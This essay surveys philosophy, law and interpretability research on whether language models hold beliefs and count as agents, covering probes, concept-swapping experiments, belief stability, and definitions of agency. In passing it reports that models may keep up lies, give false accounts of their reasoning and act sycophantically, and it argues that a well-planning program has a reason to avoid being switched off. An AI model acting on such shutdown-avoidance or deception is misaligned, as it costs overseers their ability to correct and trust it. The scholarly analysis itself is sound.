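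Smith and colleagues think the first instruction may really have changed what the model believed about itself, while the MASK stories only gave it a part to play. The model said something false in both cases, so the researchers told them apart by changing the instructions and asking further questions. Dennett would approve of this method, since he judges an interpretation by how well it predicts behaviour in many situations. But the researchers also point out that if a model is keeping up a lie, its answers to further questions may be part of the lie. They suggest that in the worst case there may be no definite answer to what a current model believes.

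People also say different things in different company, and an actor who plays Hamlet does not believe he is a prince. But we can usually predict what the actor will do after the performance from beliefs he held throughout. If one sentence from a developer can change a model's beliefs about what it is, the stable pattern may belong to a single conversation and not to the model, which may be holding thousands of others at the same time. We therefore have to say which thing we are interpreting before we can say what ChatGPT believes. The title of Chalmers's paper refers to this problem.

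### What did the trading program know?

Courts sometimes have to decide what a party to a contract knew, even when a program made the contract and no person was aware of it at the time. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, proposes using the intentional stance. He argues that we can attribute knowledge and other cognitive states to software agents because this is the best way to understand what they do. These states matter legally when a user lets an agent act on its own knowledge without checking its choices. Courts could then apply rules designed for people to the agent's contracts and to the harm it causes, although the agent would have no rights or duties of its own. Sartor (2006), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, had already concluded that the law may recognise such an agent as its user's representative. A judge could accept either proposal without deciding whether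 Searle or Dennett is right about belief.

Singapore's courts took a different approach in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. The programmer had set the program to offer ether, one of the currencies, at 10 bitcoin each if it ever lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the data. Quoine's system then bought ether from B2C2 on behalf of other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

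Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which could make the contracts void. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge said in 2019 that the programs had "no mind of their own" and did only what their programmers had told them to. In 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed, by four judges to one, that what mattered was the programmer's knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price in order to profit from such a mistake, so the defence failed. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

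Looking to the programmer makes sense for a program of this kind. From the intentional stance, we can say little about it except that it lacked data and offered the price it was programmed to offer. The trial judge left open whether the law should treat a more independent program differently.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a case about an airline chatbot that had told a grieving customer he could claim a reduced fare after his journey, which was against the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot believed, because the case depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care and not on what anyone knew.

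Knowledge would matter if a language-model agent were buying a sofa for its user and the seller typed £90 when they meant £900. Suppose the agent has read an earlier message from the seller giving the right price, notes in its working that £90 must be a slip, and accepts at once. The user is asleep, and the people who trained the model don't know about the sale. If only their knowledge counts, nobody on the buyer's side knew about the mistake, and the user may be able to keep the bargain. On Sartor's approach, a court could find that the agent knew, and treat the user like someone whose human assistant had done the same.

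## Do language models contain states that work like beliefs?

The agent that bought the sofa wrote in its reasoning that the £90 price must be a mistake. This note may not be an accurate record of what the agent believed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites experiments suggesting that models often give false reasons for their answers. We have to look at the network to find out whether anything inside the agent marked the price as wrong.

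Researchers can examine a network far more thoroughly than neuroscientists can examine a brain. They can read or change any number it computes and run it again from the same starting point. But they need to know what would count as finding a belief.

### What a state has to do

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activity in a network to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A thermostat's metal strip meets all three if its job is to track the temperature of the room. A stone warming in the sun also carries information about temperature but doesn't use it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that a rock, unlike a thermometer, does not have the function of representing temperature.

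*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition about error. Harding wanted representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so we don't need misrepresentation to identify a representation. An example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) favours Harding. Part of a small network signals whether two faces have the same expression, and the network uses this signal to label its input. If the signal is "same" when the expressions differ, the network gives the wrong label, and a natural explanation is that this part misrepresented the faces.

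A state that tracks whether a noun is plural may represent something, but it isn't a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a way in which a model internally marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right about plain facts that the model should know.
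- Coherence: the marks fit together. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same kind of mark works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks in working out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to models partly to explain why they perform so well, and beliefs would explain that only if most of them were true. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic condition. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still keep track of it, but researchers would struggle to find those representations. Failing the uniformity condition is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use condition.

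### Reading a network and changing it

A probe is a separate, usually simple program that researchers train to predict something from the numbers each layer of a language model computes for each token. To build a probe for truth, they give the model many true and false sentences, record the numbers at one layer, and train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones. They then test it on sentences not used in training. A typical probe uses a "direction", a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for true sentences and low for false ones.

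A successful probe shows that the numbers inside a network carry information about truth, but not that the network uses that information. A geologist can likewise tell which way a glacier moved from the scratches on a boulder, though the boulder makes no use of them. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. If the network merely stored the digits in "17 × 24 = 408", a large enough probe could learn to multiply and correctly classify the equation as true, even though the network had never checked it.

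*Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains. Information that a scientist could decode from one brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

To test whether a network uses a state, researchers change some of the network's internal numbers while it is running and check its output. Disrupting almost any part of a network will change its output somehow, so the output has to change in the way we would expect if the state had its supposed content.

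### The Othello board and the early truth probes

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on sixty-four squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs changes their colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello games. As Chalmers describes, they used probes to detect from the network's activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. They then altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white disc on a square that really held a black one. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board.

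This is much better evidence than a probe alone could provide. The activity carried information about the board, the network used that information, and after the change the activity was wrong about the game. Since the network had seen only lists of moves, theories of what determines a state's content may differ on whether its states were about a board or only about patterns in the lists. Still, the network had developed, without a programmer putting it there, something that works like the stored board in a hand-written chess program.

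Representations of truth were harder to find. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Penguins can fly" but never "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

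A probe trained on any collection of plain facts may have learned to detect something other than truth, because the true sentences are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labelled examples by searching for a pattern that treated sentences consistently, for instance a sentence and its negation. But other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are roughly consistent in this way too, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was also fragile.

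Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between closely related kinds of sentence, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. The result may only show that looking for one direction at one layer is too simple, since the probes also worked better at later layers when sentences combined several claims.

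In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to edit a single fact in a language model. They scrambled the numbers that represented the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris" when asked where the tower was. Then they restored the original numbers one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Certain numbers in a middle layer had the most effect, apart from those in the last layer. After they adjusted this middle layer, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised visitors to fly there.

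The advice is what we would expect from someone who believed the tower was in Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also treated "cheese" and "fromage" as unrelated. The edited state influenced what the model wrote, but it lacked the coherence we expect of a belief.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how a Claude model identifies the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried similar swaps on many more questions, also with Claude models.

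For a word such as "spider", the researchers find the direction in the network's activity that makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later on. They calculate how small changes at one layer would affect the final layer, then average the results over a thousand texts. Averaging separates the general tendency to produce "spider" from the word's role in any particular text. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of the activity lies along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged.

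One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the model's middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer became 6. Across fifty questions with an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the right answer for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

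The model seems to have identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. To check whether the "spider" direction simply included some of the direction for "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If that explained the result, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth in the network, but swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier.

If Ava believes that a visitor is from France, she can use this belief to guess the visitor's language or to name the capital of the visitor's country. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping a single concept in a language model would likewise change its answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in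 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The failures mostly involved concepts that the method had barely detected before the swap, so some may be due to the method rather than the model.

The same researchers also showed that much of what a probe picks up can make little difference to the model's answer. They built probes for the unspoken step in ninety questions, then split each probe into their word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation the probe measured, yet swapping them changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the remainder from affecting the word directions.

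Another experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, for example, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The method detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, although replacing it affected only some of them.

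It is unclear whether the model believed that the passage was in Spanish or in French. A sceptic can say that a real belief about the language would also have affected the writing. The model's defender can answer that people are divided in similar ways. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain can guess an object's location more accurately than chance, while insisting that they see nothing. Fluent speakers also don't usually consult a belief about which language they are speaking. The defender's answer seems reasonable, but it means that these word directions are not a complete record of what guides the model. Anthropic reports that Claude still held normal conversations when researchers prevented it from using these directions, although it lost more complex kinds of reasoning.

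### From a concept to a belief

Suppose we found the concepts *dentist*, *Thursday* and *clash* active in the calendar agent. The agent might be representing that Thursday's dentist appointment clashes with something, or that it doesn't. Even if we knew which, we wouldn't know whether the agent believed it, wanted it, or was only supposing it while deciding what to do.

Chalmers argues that we therefore need "propositional interpretability", which means interpreting a system in terms of its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the dentist is free on Friday. A propositional attitude is a state like believing or wanting that to be so. In his example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, and it matters greatly whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

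A feature that researchers have labelled with a word may not be a concept. In 2024 Anthropic trained a second network to describe the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet in terms of 34 million features, only about a hundred of which were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when it was strengthened, Claude kept talking about the bridge. Another was active when Claude was sycophantic. But Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so that feature may reflect how the model was behaving rather than anything it was representing.

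Researchers have made some progress in detecting how models combine concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, for example. This worked only for kinds of fact that the researchers had chosen in advance. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may find *spider*, *legs* and *eight* but cannot show how they are connected.

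Identifying the attitude is harder still, as three of their examples suggest. In the question about webs, "spider" worked like a judgement about which animal the question meant. When the model wrote a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," they found "fight" before it had started the second line, which ended "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so "fight" worked like a plan. In the third, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and they found "orange", which was neither a judgement nor a plan. The method produced a word each time, but we could identify the attitude, if any, only from the role the word played in what followed.

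Chalmers thinks that information and use both help determine what a state represents, and that use is especially important for telling belief from desire. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Researchers can train a probe for belief on sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no similar list of what a model wants. Chalmers nevertheless proposes a "thought log" as a long-term goal, which would record a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess-playing system, the log might include the goal of winning, followed by a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

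Chalmers lets the log include "generalized" attitudes. He intends these, like his quasi-beliefs, to avoid disputes about minds. A thermostat could then count as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and aiming at 70. Such attitudes may be all an engineer needs. But if a thermostat has them, finding them in a language model doesn't show that the model is more like a mind than a thermostat is.

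### Do the supposed beliefs hold steady?

Ava's belief that Oslo is in Norway doesn't weaken when someone reminds her that Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs should also remain stable, because nobody had good ways to measure this. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, have since proposed one. They use a probe to sort claims into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it has no view. For each believed claim *P*, they take every other claim *x* that the model does not disbelieve and apply the probe to a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is then:

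stability(*P*) = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x*)

Here *t* is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any claim it classed as a belief. A stability of 1 means that no other claim the model accepts or leaves open would lower *P* below *t*.

They tested twelve models with between 3 billion and 72 billion adjustable numbers. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probabilities usually came close to satisfying the rules of probability the researchers applied, but few satisfied them exactly. How strongly a model supported a claim accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers also repeatedly challenged each model in conversation about claims it had supported equally strongly. In 83.3% of the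 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable claims changed more on average.

This link to behaviour suggests that the probe measures something relevant. But the researchers did not test whether changing what the probe reads would change how a model responds to a challenge. And because the same claims tended to be fragile across models, some of the pattern may come from the claims or the measurement method.

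*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that a model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still abandon it when shown a misleading document or the opinions of other supposed speakers. In tests on four models, an answer was much more likely to survive this pressure if the model also answered related questions consistently, such as questions about what the answer implied. Training designed to connect related facts made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle. This is some evidence that stability comes from how a fact fits with others, as it often does for people.

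More favourable evidence comes from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour could reveal a model's beliefs, partly because nobody can pay a model for winning a bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models which hypothetical bets they would take, along with other questions. In one setting, a model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. For each of 500 cases, it received sixteen prompts, which might ask it to estimate the probability, decide whether to order a test, or choose whether to accept a bet at certain odds. The other settings were a game in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf and a task of predicting the results of social science experiments.

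Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. Their predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means putting every pair of cases in the right order. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve these predictions. Predictions for weaker models were much worse.

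These results suggest that capable models are coherent across differently worded questions and, to some extent, across subjects. They don't show that any internal state encodes the inferred degree of belief, and Block's enormous table of replies could pass the same test. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed considerably while it reasoned about a case. People also reason in order to change their minds, so this alone doesn't count against models having beliefs. But together with the shifts under role-play, this change suggests that some beliefs belong to a single run of a model rather than to the model as a whole.

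### Which systems meet the conditions?

| Condition | Stone | Thermostat | Hand-written chess program | Capable language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some states |
| Can be wrong | No | Yes, if its job is to track the room | Yes, if its job is to track the game | Yes, if training gave the state such a job |
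| Accuracy | No beliefs to assess | Usually right about the room | Right about the board | Good on plain facts |
| Coherence | No beliefs to assess | Too few states to test | Good, within chess | Fairly good, but some answers give way easily |
| Uniformity | No beliefs to assess | One subject only | One subject only | Good in behaviour, doubtful inside |
| Use as a belief | No | Only to switch the heating | Only to choose moves | In many answers, but not in every task |

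Representation in Harding's sense is therefore fairly common, and a language model can have it without anything like a mind. Language models differ most from the other three cases in belief, because one state can affect answers about a country's capital, language and continent. The best evidence that models use such states comes from Anthropic's tests on its own Claude 4.5 models. The evidence about stability comes mostly from smaller models, and the best evidence of coherence comes from the behaviour of the most capable ones. So these studies do not show that any one model meets all the conditions.

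Researchers could test the calendar agent in a similar way. They would first find a state that occurs when appointments clash, whether the agent learns of the clash from a calendar or from an email, and then remove that state while leaving the calendar unchanged. If the agent stopped looking for another day and told its user that Thursday was free, the state would function much like a belief. If it told her that Thursday was free but still emailed the dentist to ask for Friday, we would have the same difficulty as with the Spanish passage.

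## What separates an agent from an ordinary program or a thing?

Engineers call the calendar program an agent whether or not its states work like beliefs. In everyday English, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does, and the program is clearly an agent in that sense. Philosophers call something an agent if it acts at all. For example, a woman acts if she jumps into a river, but not if she slips and falls in. Agency, the capacity to act, usually involves steering what happens towards a goal, and it is less clear that the calendar program can do this. Perhaps its user and makers act by means of it, as a carpenter does with a hammer. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a May 2026 symposium, Facal (2026) notes that people increasingly describe machines as agents, but they may be using the word in either sense.

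### Agents in computer science

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge defines agents in a way that is close to the everyday sense. *Theoretical Foundations of the A2RD Project* (2018) reports his definition of an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet the objectives people have delegated to it. Other definitions are stricter. In one definition collected in *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009), agents persist, unlike subroutines, which are pieces of code that run when called by another part of a program and then stop. Agents in this definition also have "their own agendas", while Wooldridge's pursue objectives that people give them.

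Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs in their 1996 paper *Is it an Agent, or Just a Program?* They define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program reads the hours people have worked and prints payslips. It is just a program, because the payslips normally don't affect what it reads next and it stops after each run. A spelling checker run on a finished letter is not an agent either, but one that monitors someone's typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might be.

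Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat meets their definition, since the heating it turns on changes the temperature it responds to. A stone does not, because it senses nothing. A language model that answers a single question is like the payroll program. Once software connects it to tools such as email, the messages it sends affect the replies it reads later, so the whole system has a much better claim to be an agent. But if a thermostat qualifies, it is pursuing its own agenda when it keeps a room at a temperature somebody else chose, which is a very weak sense of "own".

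### A list called "beliefs"

Some programmers have built agents around data structures that they named beliefs, desires and intentions. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is a commitment that saves a person from reconsidering everything at every moment. In a delivery robot built this way, the list of beliefs might include "door 3 is locked", and the list of desires might include "parcel delivered to room 12". On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from the robot's sensors, picks a desire it can satisfy, stores a plan for doing so as an intention, and carries out the next step. It keeps to the plan until the plan succeeds or the list of beliefs shows that it can't.

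Drew McDermott, an American computer scientist, warned in 1976 against taking the names programmers give their procedures at face value. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has not shown that it understands anything, and may fool himself as well as his readers. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone was still convinced.

If we rename the robot's lists in the same way, it will behave exactly as before. So the case for saying it has beliefs must depend on what the lists do, such as sending it through another door when door 3 is locked. McDermott's warning also applies in reverse. Nobody wrote a list called "intentions" into the calendar agent's language model, but training may have produced something that works like one.

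### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid mental terms altogether. They wanted to show that a program could be a source of good or evil without having a mind, and they propose three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
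- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer takes into account. Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for thirty seconds. A rock meets none of the criteria. A pendulum is autonomous, because it keeps swinging with nothing pushing it, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A person meets all three. Floridi says the rock would count as interactive if we watched long enough to see the weather wear it away.

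He rates a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. Yet he says that a hospital thermostat that monitors both the patients and the temperature is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. This is odd, because the hospital thermostat is the more elaborate device. He may be including its internal state among the features we can observe, but then his ratings depend heavily on the choice of level.

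We can apply the criteria to the four test cases from the point of view of an ordinary user, who sees the inputs and outputs.

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, on Floridi's first rating |
| Hand-written chess program | Yes | Yes, if it keeps calculating during the opponent's turn | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes, while it works through a task | Yes, if it changes its habits when corrected |

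Menace, a machine made of matchboxes, shows why the user's point of view matters. The British researcher Donald Michie described it in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of the 304 positions in which it might have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads used in that game. After a draw, the operator adds another bead of the same colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. After enough games, Menace no longer loses.

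Someone who watches a single game can't tell that Menace learns. An observer of a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. But an observer who can also see inside the boxes finds that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random, and that only the number of beads varies. Floridi says Menace is not an agent at this level.

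The language-model agent is similar. If its user tells it never to book anything before ten, it stops suggesting nine o'clock, and she sees its behaviour change. But an engineer who can read everything that enters the model sees the same fixed calculation applied to a longer text.

It seems strange that a program could stop being an agent because somebody published its code. Floridi answers that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that we can compare levels by how well they serve it. Critics are not satisfied, and *levels of abstraction and morality* denies that any level is the natural one. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* separates the user's view from the designer's. It argues that, from the designer's view, a program controlled by a table it can't modify is not a moral agent, so its designer remains fully responsible for what it does.

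The designer's view may well be the right one for assigning blame, but we can't use it to show that people are agents and programs are not, because people would fail the same test. Nothing is adaptable when we describe it in enough detail. If we could observe every particle in Ava's brain, her learning to ski would also look like a change of state under laws that never change.

Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the criteria are too broad, since octopus tentacles also meet them. He rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents in the way that people and other organisms are. A defender of the criteria could accept that tentacles are agents, since most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms. But then an agent in this sense could be a part of something else that has the goals.

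### What a bacterium has

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from living things. They require an agent to define its own individuality, meaning that its own activity separates it from its surroundings. It must also be an active source of what passes between it and its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. And it must regulate this activity according to its own norms.

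A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes and repairs the membrane that encloses it. It spends energy on swimming, whereas a speck of dust only drifts. When it swims towards sugar, it can do well or badly by a standard that nobody set for it, because without food its chemistry breaks down and it ceases to exist. A stone has an edge but does nothing to maintain it, and nothing that happens to the stone is a failure on its part.

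Most software doesn't qualify. The thermostat's target temperature is a norm, but it belongs to the people in the room, and the thermostat lasts just as long if it gets the temperature wrong. A chess program can lose every game and remain intact. The language-model agent's process ends when its task does, and engineers keep its computers running whether or not it finds the dentist a free hour. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped that a better definition would help people create artificial agents, so they were not trying to rule out machines. Dennett's robot, which has to find its own energy for four hundred years, would come much closer to meeting their conditions.

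*Desire homuncularism* uses the phrase "skin in the game" for a similar idea. It suggests that a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down, while one that cares about them is more likely to fight for them. This may be too optimistic about indifferent systems. Suppose someone tells a program to book forty appointments by Friday. It can't finish if someone switches it off on Wednesday, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nothing matters to it.

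People do not always act to preserve themselves. A hunger striker acts against the needs of her own body, yet she is clearly an agent. Defenders of the view that agency requires self-maintenance can reply that her ability to set such a goal developed in an organism that had been keeping itself alive for years. But that describes how human agency arose, and agency might arise in other ways.

### Comparing an agent with a device

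*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation. A system can be described as a device, by stating directly which output follows which input, or as an agent, by stating a goal and predicting whatever actions would best achieve it. The calculation shows which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

If both kinds start out equally likely, the answer comes from a simple formula:

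probability that it is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the system's observed behavior under the agent descriptions taken together, and *D* is its probability under the device descriptions.

Suppose something on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and at each step only one of these moves would take it closer to a red balloon. We watch it make ten moves, and each takes it closer. A goal-seeker that makes the best move nine times out of ten would do this with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Something that moved at random would do it with probability 0.25^10, or about 0.00000095. If these were the only two possibilities, we could be almost certain that it was seeking the balloon.

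But a device might follow a rule instead of moving at random. For example, it could repeat its last move nine times out of ten and otherwise choose equally among the other three directions. The next table compares a straight path to the balloon with one that turns four times to get around obstacles.

| Description | Ten moves in a straight line | Ten moves with four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 0.35 | 0.35 |
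| Random mover | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |
| "Repeat your last move" | 0.35 | 0.00000066 |

When something moves along a straight path, a simple rule predicts its movement as well as a goal does, so we can't tell whether it is an agent or a device. A winding path is better evidence of a goal, unless another simple rule also predicts the turns. A stone rolling down a smooth hill is like the straight path, because "it wants to reach the bottom" and "it rolls to the lowest spot next to it" both fit what it does. We could test the two explanations by digging a hollow halfway down. The stone would stay in the hollow, as the rule predicts, even though climbing out would let it reach the bottom.

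Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a go-playing program, is at the opposite end from the stone. It can play well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary settings, so "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter description.

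In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons, and each agent description gives it one balloon as its goal. The device descriptions base each move on the last move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. The triangle can face six kinds of square and have made any of four last moves, so there are 24 situations and 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible fixed rules. One of these rules makes the triangle follow the walls. Orseau and colleagues also allow an agent to change its goal now and then, as people do, and still count it as an agent.

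For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose giving each device description a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to state it. But a device description can include a planner along with the goal, so the device explanation never becomes much less probable than the agent one, no matter how purposeful the behaviour. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. If this penalty doesn't count the computation agents use to plan, everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose a compensating penalty on goals. These repairs are reasonable, but they make the result depend partly on how we set the penalties. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

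Another limitation of the method is that behaviour can show that there is a goal without showing whose it is. If a child steers a toy car round the furniture to the door, the car's path fits the goal of reaching the door very well, but the goal is the child's.

### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on intervention. It describes agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A summary of the work, also titled *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the best possible size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

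It is harder for a thermostat to pass this test than to meet Franklin and Graesser's definition. Suppose an electrician rewires a house so that the thermostat's switch turns on the air conditioning instead of the heating. As the room gets colder, the metal strip keeps the switch closed, and the room gets colder still. A person who wanted to be warm would soon try something else. The thermostat does have a connection with its purpose, but it comes through its makers, who would have adapted the design if closing the switch had cooled rooms.

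We could test the calendar agent the same way. If the dentist switches from email to telephone bookings, an agent with access to a telephone passes if it calls instead. A hand-written chess program passes in a limited way. If we change the rules stored in its memory so that bishops move like rooks, its search will find different moves, but it would not detect the change if its opponent just began to play by the new rules.

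### A choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency only after making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

An agent needs a boundary, but we can often draw one in several reasonable places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or of the surroundings. We might draw the calendar agent's boundary around the language model alone or include its tools and notes.

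An agent also has to be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. But Kenton and colleagues' method can identify agents only after someone has chosen which variables to include in a causal model, and a different choice can change whether the method finds an agent.

Goals are difficult to use as a test because we can find one for anything. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically when researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour what it is trying to maximise. A reward of zero for every action always fits the behaviour, because every action is then equally good. We need some further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations,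 to rule this answer out.

Finally, an agent has to adapt. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the program itself has to change. The same problem arises with Menace's matchboxes.

Abel and colleagues are right that we can't measure agency without making such choices, but they also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither description is arbitrary. Physicists also have exact rules for converting between frames, and they agree about some things in every frame, such as whether two trains collided. Abel and colleagues don't yet offer such rules and leave the mathematical definition of frames to future work. Until then, we don't know whether some systems would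 count as agents in every reasonable frame, leaving aside very strange ones such as a frame in which a rock wants to convince us it is a rock.

### Baker's argument that computers can't act

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act because they can't have intentions. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
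2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. Therefore, machines are not agents.

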